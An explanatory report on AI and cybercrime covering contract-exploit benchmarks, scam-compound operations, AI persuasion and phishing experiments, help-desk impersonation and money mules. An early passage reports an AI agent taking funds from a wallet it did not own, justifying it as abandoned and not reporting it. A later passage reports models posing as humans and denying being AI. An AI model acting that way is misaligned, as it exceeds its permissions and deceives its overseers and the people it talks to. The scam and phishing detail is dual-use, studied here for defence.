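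The investigators inferred that the attackers used AI because the attacks were sophisticated and the targets would have been hard to find. Some also took the sudden rise in thefts as a sign of AI use. But skilled people can carry out sophisticated attacks without AI, and thefts can rise for other reasons. Bloomberg found no evidence that the attackers had access to Mythos Preview.

In a better documented case, from June 2026, an OpenAI agent needed currency to pay fees on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum whose currency has no monetary value. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that the agent searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were public, paid the fees from one of them, and did not report what it had done. Schenck's *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (2026) says the agent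 briefly considered whether this was ethical and decided that such funds were "effectively abandoned". Tom's Hardware identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Schenck calls it an internal research model.

The agent took a resource it needed without anyone telling it to steal. It did not exploit a flaw in a contract, so the incident is weak evidence about the abilities that SCONE-bench measures. A recovery phrase is a short list of ordinary words, and anyone who knows it controls the wallet and can take the money with hardly any skill.

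### Rivals, rescuers and defenders

Most flawed contracts are not worth much to a thief. In Huang's collection, the median theft was $49,000, but one theft of $513 million made up nearly half of the $1.1 billion total. An agent that can empty small contracts may never be able to empty one of the few that hold large sums. OpenAI notes that heavily used contracts receive much more scrutiny than those in its test and may be harder to exploit.

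Other people are looking for the same flaws. Four days after Xiao and colleagues' agents found the unprotected fees, a real attacker used that flaw to take about $1,000. If two equally fast thieves ran the GPT-5 search, each would expect half of the $3,694, or $1,847, but would pay the full $3,476, so each would expect to lose about $1,600. Cheaper models would reduce this loss but also attract more rivals.

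A rescuer can also withdraw the money before a thief does. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the other flawed contract but got no reply. They were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a cryptocurrency security organisation, when an anonymous friendly hacker withdrew all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. A rescuer has to withdraw the money much as a thief would, so the same exploit can serve either purpose.

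Developers can scan their own contracts for much less than a thief spends to find an exploit. The thief pays $1,738 for each exploit because nearly every contract examined yields nothing, while a developer with one contract pays about $1.22 for a scan, or $122 for a hundred. The best time to scan is before release, since most contracts cannot be changed afterwards. In Peng's detection test, all or nearly all of the agents recognised six of the 22 flaws, so a routine scan might have prevented those thefts. But every agent missed four others, so a developer who relied on the scan alone would have released those contracts believing they were safe.

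Repairing a flaw was harder for the agents than exploiting it. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 produced a working repair in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the theft 98.9% of the time, but only 1.1% of them also let legitimate users carry on as before. Unlike a theft, which has to work only once, a repaired contract has to keep working for everyone who uses it. Cheap scans also don't protect contracts that their developers no longer maintain. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developer whose contract lost the $1,000.

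## Scam scripts and romance-baiting operations

A smart contract pays anyone who meets its conditions, but a scammer has to persuade a person to send the money. A scam script therefore depends on a worker who follows it and a victim who believes what the worker writes. Managers can make the worker follow instructions almost as mechanically as a computer would, but they cannot control the victim in the same way.

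In romance-baiting, a stranger builds a romantic or friendly relationship with someone by text message over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many people call it "pig butchering", a term some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

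### Who does what in a scam compound

Organised crime syndicates run most of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where workers live and work under guard. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only those who were physically safe, so workers who had left the compounds are probably overrepresented.

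The insiders described three stages. In the first, workers message many strangers and find out each person's age, job, family situation and investing experience. The team then decides whom to pursue. In the second, a worker with an invented identity spends weeks or months becoming part of the target's daily life. In the third, a senior operator takes over and introduces the target to a trading platform the syndicate controls. The platform displays false profits, and the operator often lets the victim withdraw a little real money at first. The operator then demands increasing amounts of money, and charges invented fees if the victim tries to withdraw the rest.

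Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of a division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87% worked on the first two stages and 13% handled extraction, management, laundering and technical infrastructure. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers from one group to the next. One worker who passed on accounts once the relationship seemed stable did not know how the company then took the victims' money.

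The 87% figure is a share of staff in a single division and doesn't measure how much each stage contributes to the takings. Gressel and colleagues treat this labour as easy to automate because it is repetitive text conversation. But if a syndicate automated all of it, the other 40 or so people would still have to do the rest of the work. They might become a bottleneck, since a fixed number of senior operators can take over only so many victims at once.

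### How far the playbook gets a beginner

Recruits with no experience of fraud use these playbooks every day, sometimes in languages they do not speak. They can copy and paste prepared dialogue, which includes replies to objections. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, told the Associated Press, "Everyone is a robot there." The judges in the DVD case described something close to this when they wrote that ordinary words can work like a program if the reader follows them without thinking.

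The syndicates have also written down some of the practical knowledge that laser builders and weapons designers left out. One survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job that explained the character's money and that most men would not ask about in detail. An experienced scammer may have learned this by trial and error, but a recruit receives it in writing.

However, recruits also receive training and supervision. A worker who had copied prepared dialogue told Gressel and colleagues about also receiving extensive training, including in how to give targets emotional support. Other insiders mentioned weeks of training. Team leaders answer questions and report disobedient workers for punishment. In some companies, a separate team supplies photographs to match the stories workers have told. The playbooks therefore work for novices partly because of training and coercion.

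Clumsy scam scripts can still work because scammers can easily try many people. Kinetz (2026) reports in *Four days to make victims fall in love* that Koorimannil targeted some 50,000 people in one month, according to records he smuggled out. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, so most of the 50,000 probably never got beyond the first few messages. In the formula *c*/*p*, *c* is so small for each opening message that the scam can survive even when *p*, the chance of success, is tiny.

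This changes as a conversation goes on. A target who loses interest after six weeks has taken up six weeks of a worker's attention, and the worker may never learn what went wrong. Syndicates therefore drop unpromising targets early, such as those who rarely reply or keep raising doubts. By the third stage, syndicates are much less willing to risk a mistake, because it could waste all the earlier work. Insiders said extraction requires improvising, reading the victim's emotions and responding at once to resistance. These skills are the hardest to put in a playbook, which helps explain why syndicates reserve extraction for senior staff.

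### An AI partner for seven days

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could do the trust-building. They recruited 32 volunteers from a university community and its wider networks, of whom 22 finished. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days they exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI agent.

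Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversations platonic. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The agent ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and needed extensive additional software to pass as a person. The software split long replies into short messages, added typing errors, delayed answers, restarted conversations after a long silence and took the agent offline at night. It also summarised each day's chat so that the agent could refer to it later.

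At the end, the volunteers rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall (*p* = 0.007, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two partners were equally trusted). It also scored higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection. The differences in reliability and in trust specific to online communication were too small to rule out chance. The volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as an unusually good listener.

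On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. This replaced the scammer's request to join a fake trading platform, because the researchers could not ethically take anyone's money. When the AI asked, 46% of the volunteers agreed to install the app, compared with 18% when the person asked.

With 22 volunteers, those percentages correspond to about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no *p*-value. Since every volunteer met both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the AI's, a standard exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, it is about 0.18, which is weak evidence. The person recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, so the choice of app may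 account for some of the gap.

The volunteers were probably more willing to comply with either partner because they had agreed to talk to both, and both introduced themselves as members of the study team. Installing a free app at a study team member's request is much less risky than sending savings to a stranger. The experiment also skipped the first stage, in which most targets never reply or soon lose interest.

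The comparison is also weak evidence about professional scammers, because six hours of training is much less than real operators get. It is fairly good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a false identity for a week and win people's affection. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since nearly all the volunteers who became suspicious during the week had decided they were talking to a person.

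### Persuading people to part with money

A much larger experiment did involve real money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

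People who had talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is better established, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

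The participants were donating money they had just received to a genuine charity, whereas a romance-baiting victim may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, often after weeks of doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation when they offered the same participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. A scammer who writes every day would not need the effect of one conversation to last that long, but nobody has shown that repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

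Another part of the study suggests that an AI loses some of its advantage when it has to pass as human. In tests on political opinions, the AI models also persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

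Gressel's agent worked under similar limits, and its personas wrote messages of only 10 to 30 words. An AI posing as a romantic partner therefore cannot supply information rapidly, which seems to have given Hackenburg's models their advantage. To be useful to a syndicate, though, it only has to do about as well as a frightened recruit with a playbook, in many conversations at once.

Accuracy hardly affected persuasion either. Participants were largely unable to recognise false claims, and their suspicion that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this in political conversations, where people may check claims less carefully than they would before investing their savings.

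### What a scammer still has to buy

Some of the other things an operation needs are cheap. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that identity documents cost $70 to $100 for each dating or social media profile. One worker had heard that a copy of a trading platform, including source code and phone and computer versions, cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. At those prices, one profile and a fake platform would cost roughly $300. A worker in a compound might run two dozen profiles, which would require about $1,700 to $2,400 in identity documents, plus the cost of replacing any profiles that a dating site banned.

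Software companies sell much of the rest. In *Deceptive by Design* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, examines two sets of tools that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One supplier, 007TG, offered 13 products of its own and its affiliates', including software for running many accounts at once, temporary phone numbers and virtual payment cards. The other, KT, sold translation in more than 100 languages and a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that could play a role using specialist knowledge the customer supplied. C4ADS thinks the developers may have designed the tools for scammers, but both suppliers presented them as marketing aids for companies expanding abroad. 007TG shut down in December 2025, saying that hackers had broken into its systems.

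The insiders gave no comparable prices for supervision, protection, skilled extraction or laundering. Compound managers secure protection from local authorities, and a Pulitzer Center account of workers' experiences describes several compounds operating openly in Myanmar's borderlands. A newcomer can't get that protection by downloading a playbook. Workers are also expensive to acquire and hold. A team leader told one worker who wanted to leave that the company had spent too much bringing the worker to Cambodia. Another worker's family paid a $40,000 ransom to get their relative out of Myanmar, though that figure doesn't show what the company had spent.

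An operation also needs cash for the small withdrawals that convince victims the platform is real, and someone to launder the proceeds (see the later section on cashing out). The script is therefore close to executable for winning a stranger's trust, but much less so for obtaining money. A lone scammer with a playbook, a profile and a copied platform could try the whole scheme on a small scale. The syndicates' advantage is that they run it with thousands of people at a time.

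Automation would remove some of these costs, because many come from using captive workers. A language model needs no dormitory, guards or smugglers, and a syndicate that used one could operate from several places instead of one large building that police can raid. The syndicate would still need accounts in good standing, a trading platform, a way to launder money and, for now, people to handle the extraction.

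### How much of the work criminals have automated

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang (2024) gave voice agents directions and simple tools for a selection of common scams from a government list. The agents could carry out the necessary actions by themselves, which was early evidence that a model could follow a scam from one step to the next. The trials did not involve the months of relationship-building that romance-baiting requires.

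From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders specifically about AI, and all 34 interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a suggested reply, or used it to translate conversations and polish their drafts. Some companies were experimenting with models that wrote opening messages or helped one worker answer several victims at once. But nobody reported fully automating the trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. The main obstacle was cost, as insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

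OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that the criminals whose accounts the company banned, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new operations around it.

An operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" took automation further. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the network used paid advertisements to attract Indonesian men to a fake dating agency. A chatbot posing as a receptionist handled the first contact and sent them to the messaging service Telegram. There, human operators used ChatGPT alongside automated replies, and a human "mentor" then pressed each target for increasingly large payments. The network automated most where mistakes mattered least, as the syndicates in Gressel's interviews had begun to do.

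OpenAI estimates that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Judging by their own messages, the scammers took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. The company describes the combination of a chatbot and human operators as unusual. It also thinks targeted advertising was an important reason people responded. A better chatbot would have been of little use to the syndicate without a way to reach people.

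Message filters are unlikely to stop romance-baiting scams at the trust-building stage. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting conversations covering the first two stages and ran them through three widely used moderation tools, none of which identified any as a scam. Trust-building messages look like ordinary friendliness, whereas tax scams are full of threats and urgency. One of the tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scam conversations. The researchers also instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as people. When asked directly whether they were AI, the models never disclosed it. OpenAI's main evidence of what Date Bait achieved was the text that the scammers entered into its models, and it would have no such evidence if a syndicate ran a model on its own computers.

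Cases from 2026 still involve many human workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published at the end of July, describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages and forge documents. The network also used it to record workers' debts and fines and to advertise for "chatters", so it evidently still needed people to hold the conversations.

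DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) reports that satellite images show at least 25 new scam compounds built in Myanmar since a crackdown near the Thai border in autumn 2025. Their owners presumably expect to fill them with workers, although they may have planned some of the buildings before the latest language models came out.

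## Phishing messages and calls to help desks

A romance-baiting scam takes weeks because the victim has to give up savings. Someone who wants to get into a company's computers can ask for much less, such as a click on a link or a password reset, and the employee who agrees may lose nothing personally. Both are forms of social engineering, which means deceiving a person into handing over money, information or access.

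Phishing is social engineering through a message that seems to come from a trustworthy sender. A criminal can send the same phishing email to millions of people, but its text is written before any of them can ask a question. A company's IT help desk resets passwords for employees who cannot log in. A criminal who calls it speaks to one person and has to respond to whatever that person says. A written guide can therefore contain a whole phishing email but only the opening of a call.

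### Twenty-eight buyers from 350 million messages

In spring 2008 computer scientists got inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, to measure how often spam works. They replaced the links in some of the messages with links to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. Over 26 days Storm sent nearly 350 million of these altered messages advertising an online pharmacy. The messages brought 10,522 visitors to the copied site, and 28 of them tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The researchers could not take payment, so they do not know how many of the 28 would have completed the purchase.

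The figure is a poor measure of how easily people are fooled, because hardly any of the messages reached a reader. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, and spam filters then caught nearly all of those. In test accounts at three large free email providers, fewer than one pharmacy message in 10,000 reached the inbox.

In another campaign, Storm's operators invited people to install a program to view an electronic postcard. The program would have added their computers to the network, but the researchers substituted a harmless one. Out of about 84 million addresses targeted, 316 people ran it. They made up 8.3% of visitors to the postcard site, whereas only 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. The postcard was free, and visitors presumably did not realise they would be giving the operators access to their computers.

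### Messages written for one reader

Spear phishing means tailoring the message to its recipient. Doing this by hand takes about half an hour per person, which is impractical for thousands of targets. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether language models could automate this work. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. One group received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, and another received an email written by human experts that offered a research collaboration. For the other two groups, an AI system searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email. A human could correct the email in only one of these two groups.

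*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at a German university with 7,741 employees. The researchers started with only email addresses, found public information linked to about half of them, and used small, freely downloadable models to turn it into 3,310 personalized emails. A researcher with phishing experience wrote the emails for another 100 employees, using the same kind of information and spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received a general message.

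The table shows the share of recipients who clicked on the link.

| Message | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General phishing email | 12% | 3.7% (by AI), 4.1% (by a person) |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (one email per recipient) |
| Written by AI for each recipient | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

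Everyone clicked less often in the German experiment, probably in part because the university had warned its staff a week earlier to expect a phishing exercise. Heiding's participants had signed up to receive emails and did not know that anyone was counting their clicks.

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI performed as well as human experts, but the experts had a harder task because they wrote one email to suit about 25 people, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. With groups that small, chance could move the 54% click rate by about 20 percentage points either way. When Czybik's human writer tailored every message, people clicked on them more than twice as often as on the AI's. That result comes from one writer and 99 delivered emails, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

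The claim that personalization by AI nearly tripled the click rate is less certain. Most people who received the general messages had no public information online, so they may have differed from those who received personalized ones in ways that affect clicking. Czybik and colleagues also sent general messages to some employees who did have public information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the message and the group. Among comparable people, the AI's emails may have come closer to doubling the click rate.

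The cost is much clearer. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email and Czybik and colleagues about three.

In a smaller test, Reuters (2025) and Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. About 11% clicked on at least one, and the rate per email must have been lower because everyone received several. Proofpoint, a security company, found that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded, but that is a rate per email, so it isn't directly comparable with the 11%.

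### What has to follow a click

A click on a phishing link gives the sender very little by itself. The sender still has to get the visitor to type a password into the page or run a program. A stolen password may not be enough if the company also asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. The account must also give access to something valuable, and the intruder has to use that access before anyone notices.

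Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a successful attack, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate businesses' websites become customers. These range from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry, with a median of 2.35%. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136. At the median rate, an AI-written email with a 54% click rate brings in 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73, and costs about five cents to produce and send, for an estimated profit of $1.68. An expert's email brings in the same amount, but half an hour of work costs $2.74 even at the average Russian wage, the lower of the two wages in their calculation, so the expert loses an estimated dollar per email.

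The profit depends heavily on the borrowed rates. If only 0.27% of those who click go on to pay, as at Storm's pharmacy, the AI-written email brings in about 20 cents. If the click rate is also only 10%, as at the German university, the email brings in less than four cents and no longer covers its cost. Storm's postcard campaign supports a higher estimate, since its 8.3% is slightly above the best rate that Heiding and colleagues considered. A criminal who wants access also doesn't need the emails to be profitable on average, because one useful account in a large company may be worth far more than $136.

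Czybik and colleagues recommend focusing on what happens after someone clicks a phishing link. Companies can require a second proof of identity, give each account only the permissions its owner needs, and divide the network so that one compromised account does not give an attacker access to the rest. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, advises organisations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

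### Callers who passed as employees

In September 2023, an attack on MGM Resorts, an American casino company, disabled slot machines and guests' digital room keys. The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023) reports that the attackers first deceived the help desk, citing a security executive familiar with the investigation. According to Claims Journal (2024), MGM expected to lose $100 million in earnings and pay another $10 million in one-time costs, but it paid no ransom. A month before the MGM attack, someone posing as an employee had contacted the help desk of a rival, Caesars Entertainment, to have a password changed.

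In a popular version of the MGM story, the attackers needed only an employee's LinkedIn page and a ten-minute call. Stay Safe Online's *MGM Data Breach Linked to Vishing* traces this version to a post on X by vx-underground, a site that collects malware, so it is not an investigator's finding. It also leaves out what the attackers did after the call. Okta, a company whose software checks employees' identities, said the attackers in a similar series of intrusions used simple deception to get in and then more advanced methods to impersonate other users. TechTarget's *MGM faces $100M loss from ransomware attack* reports that Okta later confirmed MGM was one of many customers affected.

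Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, suffered a similar intrusion in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described it to MPs that July in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person and supplying that person's details, and that an outside company was also involved. Norman did not say whether the attackers had called a help desk, though he contrasted their approach with simply asking for a password change.

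Marks & Spencer noticed the intrusion two days later and estimated that it would reduce profits by £300 million before insurance. Norman would not say whether the company had paid a ransom. The loss does not show how much the attackers earned, since much of it came from online sales lost while the company's systems were down.

A caller posing as an employee needs to know who works at the company, enough about one person to answer the help desk's questions, and what an ordinary request sounds like. Much of this may be public or available from earlier data thefts. A guide can list these requirements, but it cannot supply the facts about a particular employee or the questions the help desk worker will ask.

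A help desk can stop a well-informed impostor by relying on something the impostor does not control. Its staff can hang up and call the number they already have for the employee, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request. For accounts with wide powers, the company can require the person to appear at an office. Any of these checks would probably have defeated a caller who had only personal details. They also delay genuine employees, which makes it harder for the help desk to get people working again. Outside contractors who can grant access would have to apply the same checks.

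### Whether fixed messages are losing force

Attackers now seem to break in more often through phone calls than through email. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025. Voice phishing, or deception by telephone, was the way in for 11% of them. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% in 2024. Exploits remained the most common way in, at 32%.

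These are shares of the cases that Mandiant investigated, so they do not show whether the number of successful phishing emails fell. They may also undercount those emails, because in another 10% of cases the intruders used access from an earlier compromise, which may sometimes have started with an email.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the decline to improvements in automated defences. This explanation fits individually written messages less well than the bulk mail that Storm sent, which filters can recognise because so many people receive the same text. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues ran through it.

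A better explanation may be that a stolen password is less useful than it used to be. Where an employee also needs a code or a device to log in, a thief whose fixed message obtains only the password cannot log in. A help desk can often reset both the password and the second proof of identity. Kutscher reports that some groups, including one Mandiant calls UNC3944, target help desks specifically to get around the second proof. If so, people are about as easy to deceive by email as before, but many companies have made the deception less useful. Mandiant's figures cannot confirm this, and some attackers avoid the problem by stealing the tokens that keep a user logged in.

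### A person compared with an interpreter

People vary, so a message that 90 employees ignore may still work on the 91st, whereas an interpreter will fail on the same faulty program every time. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful to an attacker against people than against a single machine. Norman told MPs that 50,000 people worked on Marks & Spencer's systems and that the attacker had to be lucky with only one of them.

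An employee who recognises a phishing email may tell the security team, whereas an interpreter returns an error message to whoever ran the program. Suppose each recipient clicks with probability *p*, reports the message with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that somebody clicks before anybody reports is *p*/(*p* + *r*). If 10% click and 10% report, a click comes first half the time. If 30% report, a click still comes first a quarter of the time. The security team also needs time to act on a report, and an attacker can send every email within a few minutes.

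An attacker who calls a help desk has fewer chances than one who sends phishing messages. The help desk may have only a dozen people, who can warn one another about a strange request, and a failed call may reveal which employee the attacker is impersonating. Each failure therefore makes the next attempt harder, unless the attacker moves to another company.

Warnings between companies have a mixed record. Okta issued an advisory about such attacks in August 2023, the month before MGM was attacked. Marks & Spencer gave Britain's National Cyber Security Centre details of the intrusion it suffered so that the agency could alert other retailers, but Norman could only hope the alert had reached the Co-op, a supermarket chain that was also attacked.

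Training may work best against familiar kinds of messages. At the German university, 4.1% of recipients clicked on the general email, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% for similar emails it had used in 2024. Czybik and colleagues think the staff may have learned to recognise the pattern, though holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop. The personal emails had no familiar pattern, and one recipient in ten clicked on them despite the warning.

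### How much of the missing skill a model supplies

Guides to persuasion explain principles, such as appealing to authority or making an offer seem scarce, but leave readers to work out what would appeal to a particular person. A beginner with a guide could hardly do that for a hundred strangers. Heiding and colleagues put such principles into their AI system's instructions, and the system did most of the work of researching participants and writing the emails. It found accurate and useful information for 88% of participants. The researchers judged that 71% of its emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of the AI-written emails they had assessed a year earlier.

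Live conversation may not be much of an obstacle either. Fang's voice agents could already carry out common scams in 2024, and Hackenburg's text models persuaded people to give more money than professional canvassers did.

People still did some of the skilled work in the phishing experiments. Human experts wrote the instructions for Heiding's system. The Reuters reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most convincing, but four of those drew no clicks.

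In the German experiment, employees with the most public information clicked only about half as often as the others. Given more material, the models paraphrased it and lost the specific details that made the shorter profiles convincing. The human writer, who had only seven minutes, evidently chose details better. Poor selection may be a weakness of small models, since an informal trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles.

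None of these experiments tested a call to a help desk. Fang's agents and Hackenburg's models did not have to impersonate a real employee to someone whose job includes checking identities. Mandiant reports that attackers use language models to personalize their deceptions, but it does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Most of the intrusions it investigated still came from basic human and organizational failures.

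The evidence that AI replaces missing skill is therefore fairly good for emails and indirect for calls. For a few cents, a beginner can now send a stranger a personalized message that would have taken an expert half an hour to write, although the expert's may still work better. A fluent model could probably handle a phone conversation, but the attacker would still need accurate details about a real employee, and control of that employee's phone if the help desk calls back on the number it has on file.

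## Stolen bank credentials and the difficulty of cashing out

A bank password is a short text that lets anyone who types it in, along with any second code the bank requires, see the account and order a transfer. Phishing emails and malicious programs collect huge numbers of these passwords, but most stolen passwords probably never earn a thief anything, because getting into an account is much easier than keeping the money.

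### Why banks can take the money back

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued from the rules for American consumer accounts. Regulation E, a Federal Reserve rule, limits a customer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50, and most banks promise to refund all of it. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could move her own savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund. Since banks can afford to promise refunds, the researchers concluded that a bank must be able either to reverse a transfer or to show who made it. A cash machine requires a card and a PIN and usually has a camera. Western Union, which sends cash abroad, requires a visit, identification and a signature. An online transfer that needs only a password leaves little such evidence,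 so the bank has to be able to reverse it.

The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone with a genuine account who receives the stolen money and passes it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Many mules think they have found a job. A recruiter might offer work from home as a "clearing agent" for a foreign company and ask the mule to forward payments by Western Union and keep a commission. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a $9,000 transfer with a 10% commission.

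| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The stolen password only helps to convince the mule that real money has arrived. The thief gains exactly what the mule loses, and if the mule cannot repay it, one of the banks bears the loss.

Taking small amounts does little to help a thief avoid notice. To steal $10,000 in $10 transfers, the thief has to make a thousand of them without being detected. For even a 50% chance of that, the risk of detection on each transfer has to be below 0.07%.

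### Ten thousand passwords and twenty mules

Stolen bank passwords are much more plentiful than mules, the people who move the stolen money. Researchers who watched Torpig, a network of hijacked computers, found 8,310 stolen bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, most handle only one transfer and are worth slightly less than $10,000 each to the thieves. Florêncio and Herley also cite an estimate by Cisco, which sells security products, that stolen credentials could outnumber the transfers mules can handle by as much as 10,000 to one.

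Suppose a thief has 10,000 working logins and 20 mules, each able to handle one $9,000 transfer. The thief can use only 20 of the logins and receives $8,100 from each transfer, or $162,000 in total. Doubling the logins to 20,000 would add nothing, while one more mule would add $8,100. If each mule could handle five transfers before the bank froze the account, the thief would receive $810,000 with the same 20 mules.

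Thieves prefer transfers just under $10,000, above which American banks have to file a report. They would therefore gain little from using a larger collection of logins to choose accounts with more money in them.

Florêncio and Herley saw further evidence that cashing out is difficult in the prices on criminal markets, where sellers offered bank logins for no more than about 5% of the money in the accounts. One advertisement offered access to $10 million for $500. Someone who could easily empty those accounts would be unlikely to sell them so cheaply. However, they also argue that such advertisements are unreliable and that nobody had documented a completed sale, which weakens this evidence. The low prices may instead mean that many of the logins were fake.

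They also cite five thefts from American businesses and a charity, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. Transvasive's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012) objected that they had picked only cases where reversals worked. The criticism is fair, and even in those cases about $1 million was never recovered. Regulation E does not protect businesses, which also tend to keep more money in their accounts. Still, Transvasive agreed that getting money out of accounts is difficult and that mules bear much of the risk.

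The argument applies only to transfers that the account holder can deny authorizing. A romance-baiting victim makes the transfer personally, so the bank has less reason to refund it. This may be part of why scammers spend weeks persuading people to send money. Banks have also introduced payments that arrive within seconds, which leaves less time to stop a theft than there was in 2011.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

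Criminals who sell goods have a similar problem, because their customers pay by card and a bank has to accept the payments. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined everything that a spam-advertised shop needs, including its web address, servers, suppliers and bank. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites behind them. They identified 45 sales organizations dealing in medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new payment card, and worked with the card issuer to identify the bank that received each payment.

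The 76 purchases that the card issuer authorized went through just 13 banks. Three of these handled payments for the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam. The researchers weighted each seller by the amount of spam that promoted it, so this figure doesn't measure the banks' share of sales. They also assumed that all of a seller's sites used the same bank, which their purchases mostly confirmed.

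A spammer who lost a web address could buy another for less than a dollar, but replacing the bank that received the payments took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that refusing payments to such banks would do more damage than closing websites.

Much of the same team later tested this idea. Owners of drug and software brands had begun making undercover purchases and complaining to the card networks, which could identify the seller's bank and threaten it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sellers of medicines and software over two years and made 429 successful purchases. After a complaint, the seller's account with the bank nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

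Accounts also disappeared for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared what happened to their next purchase in each case.

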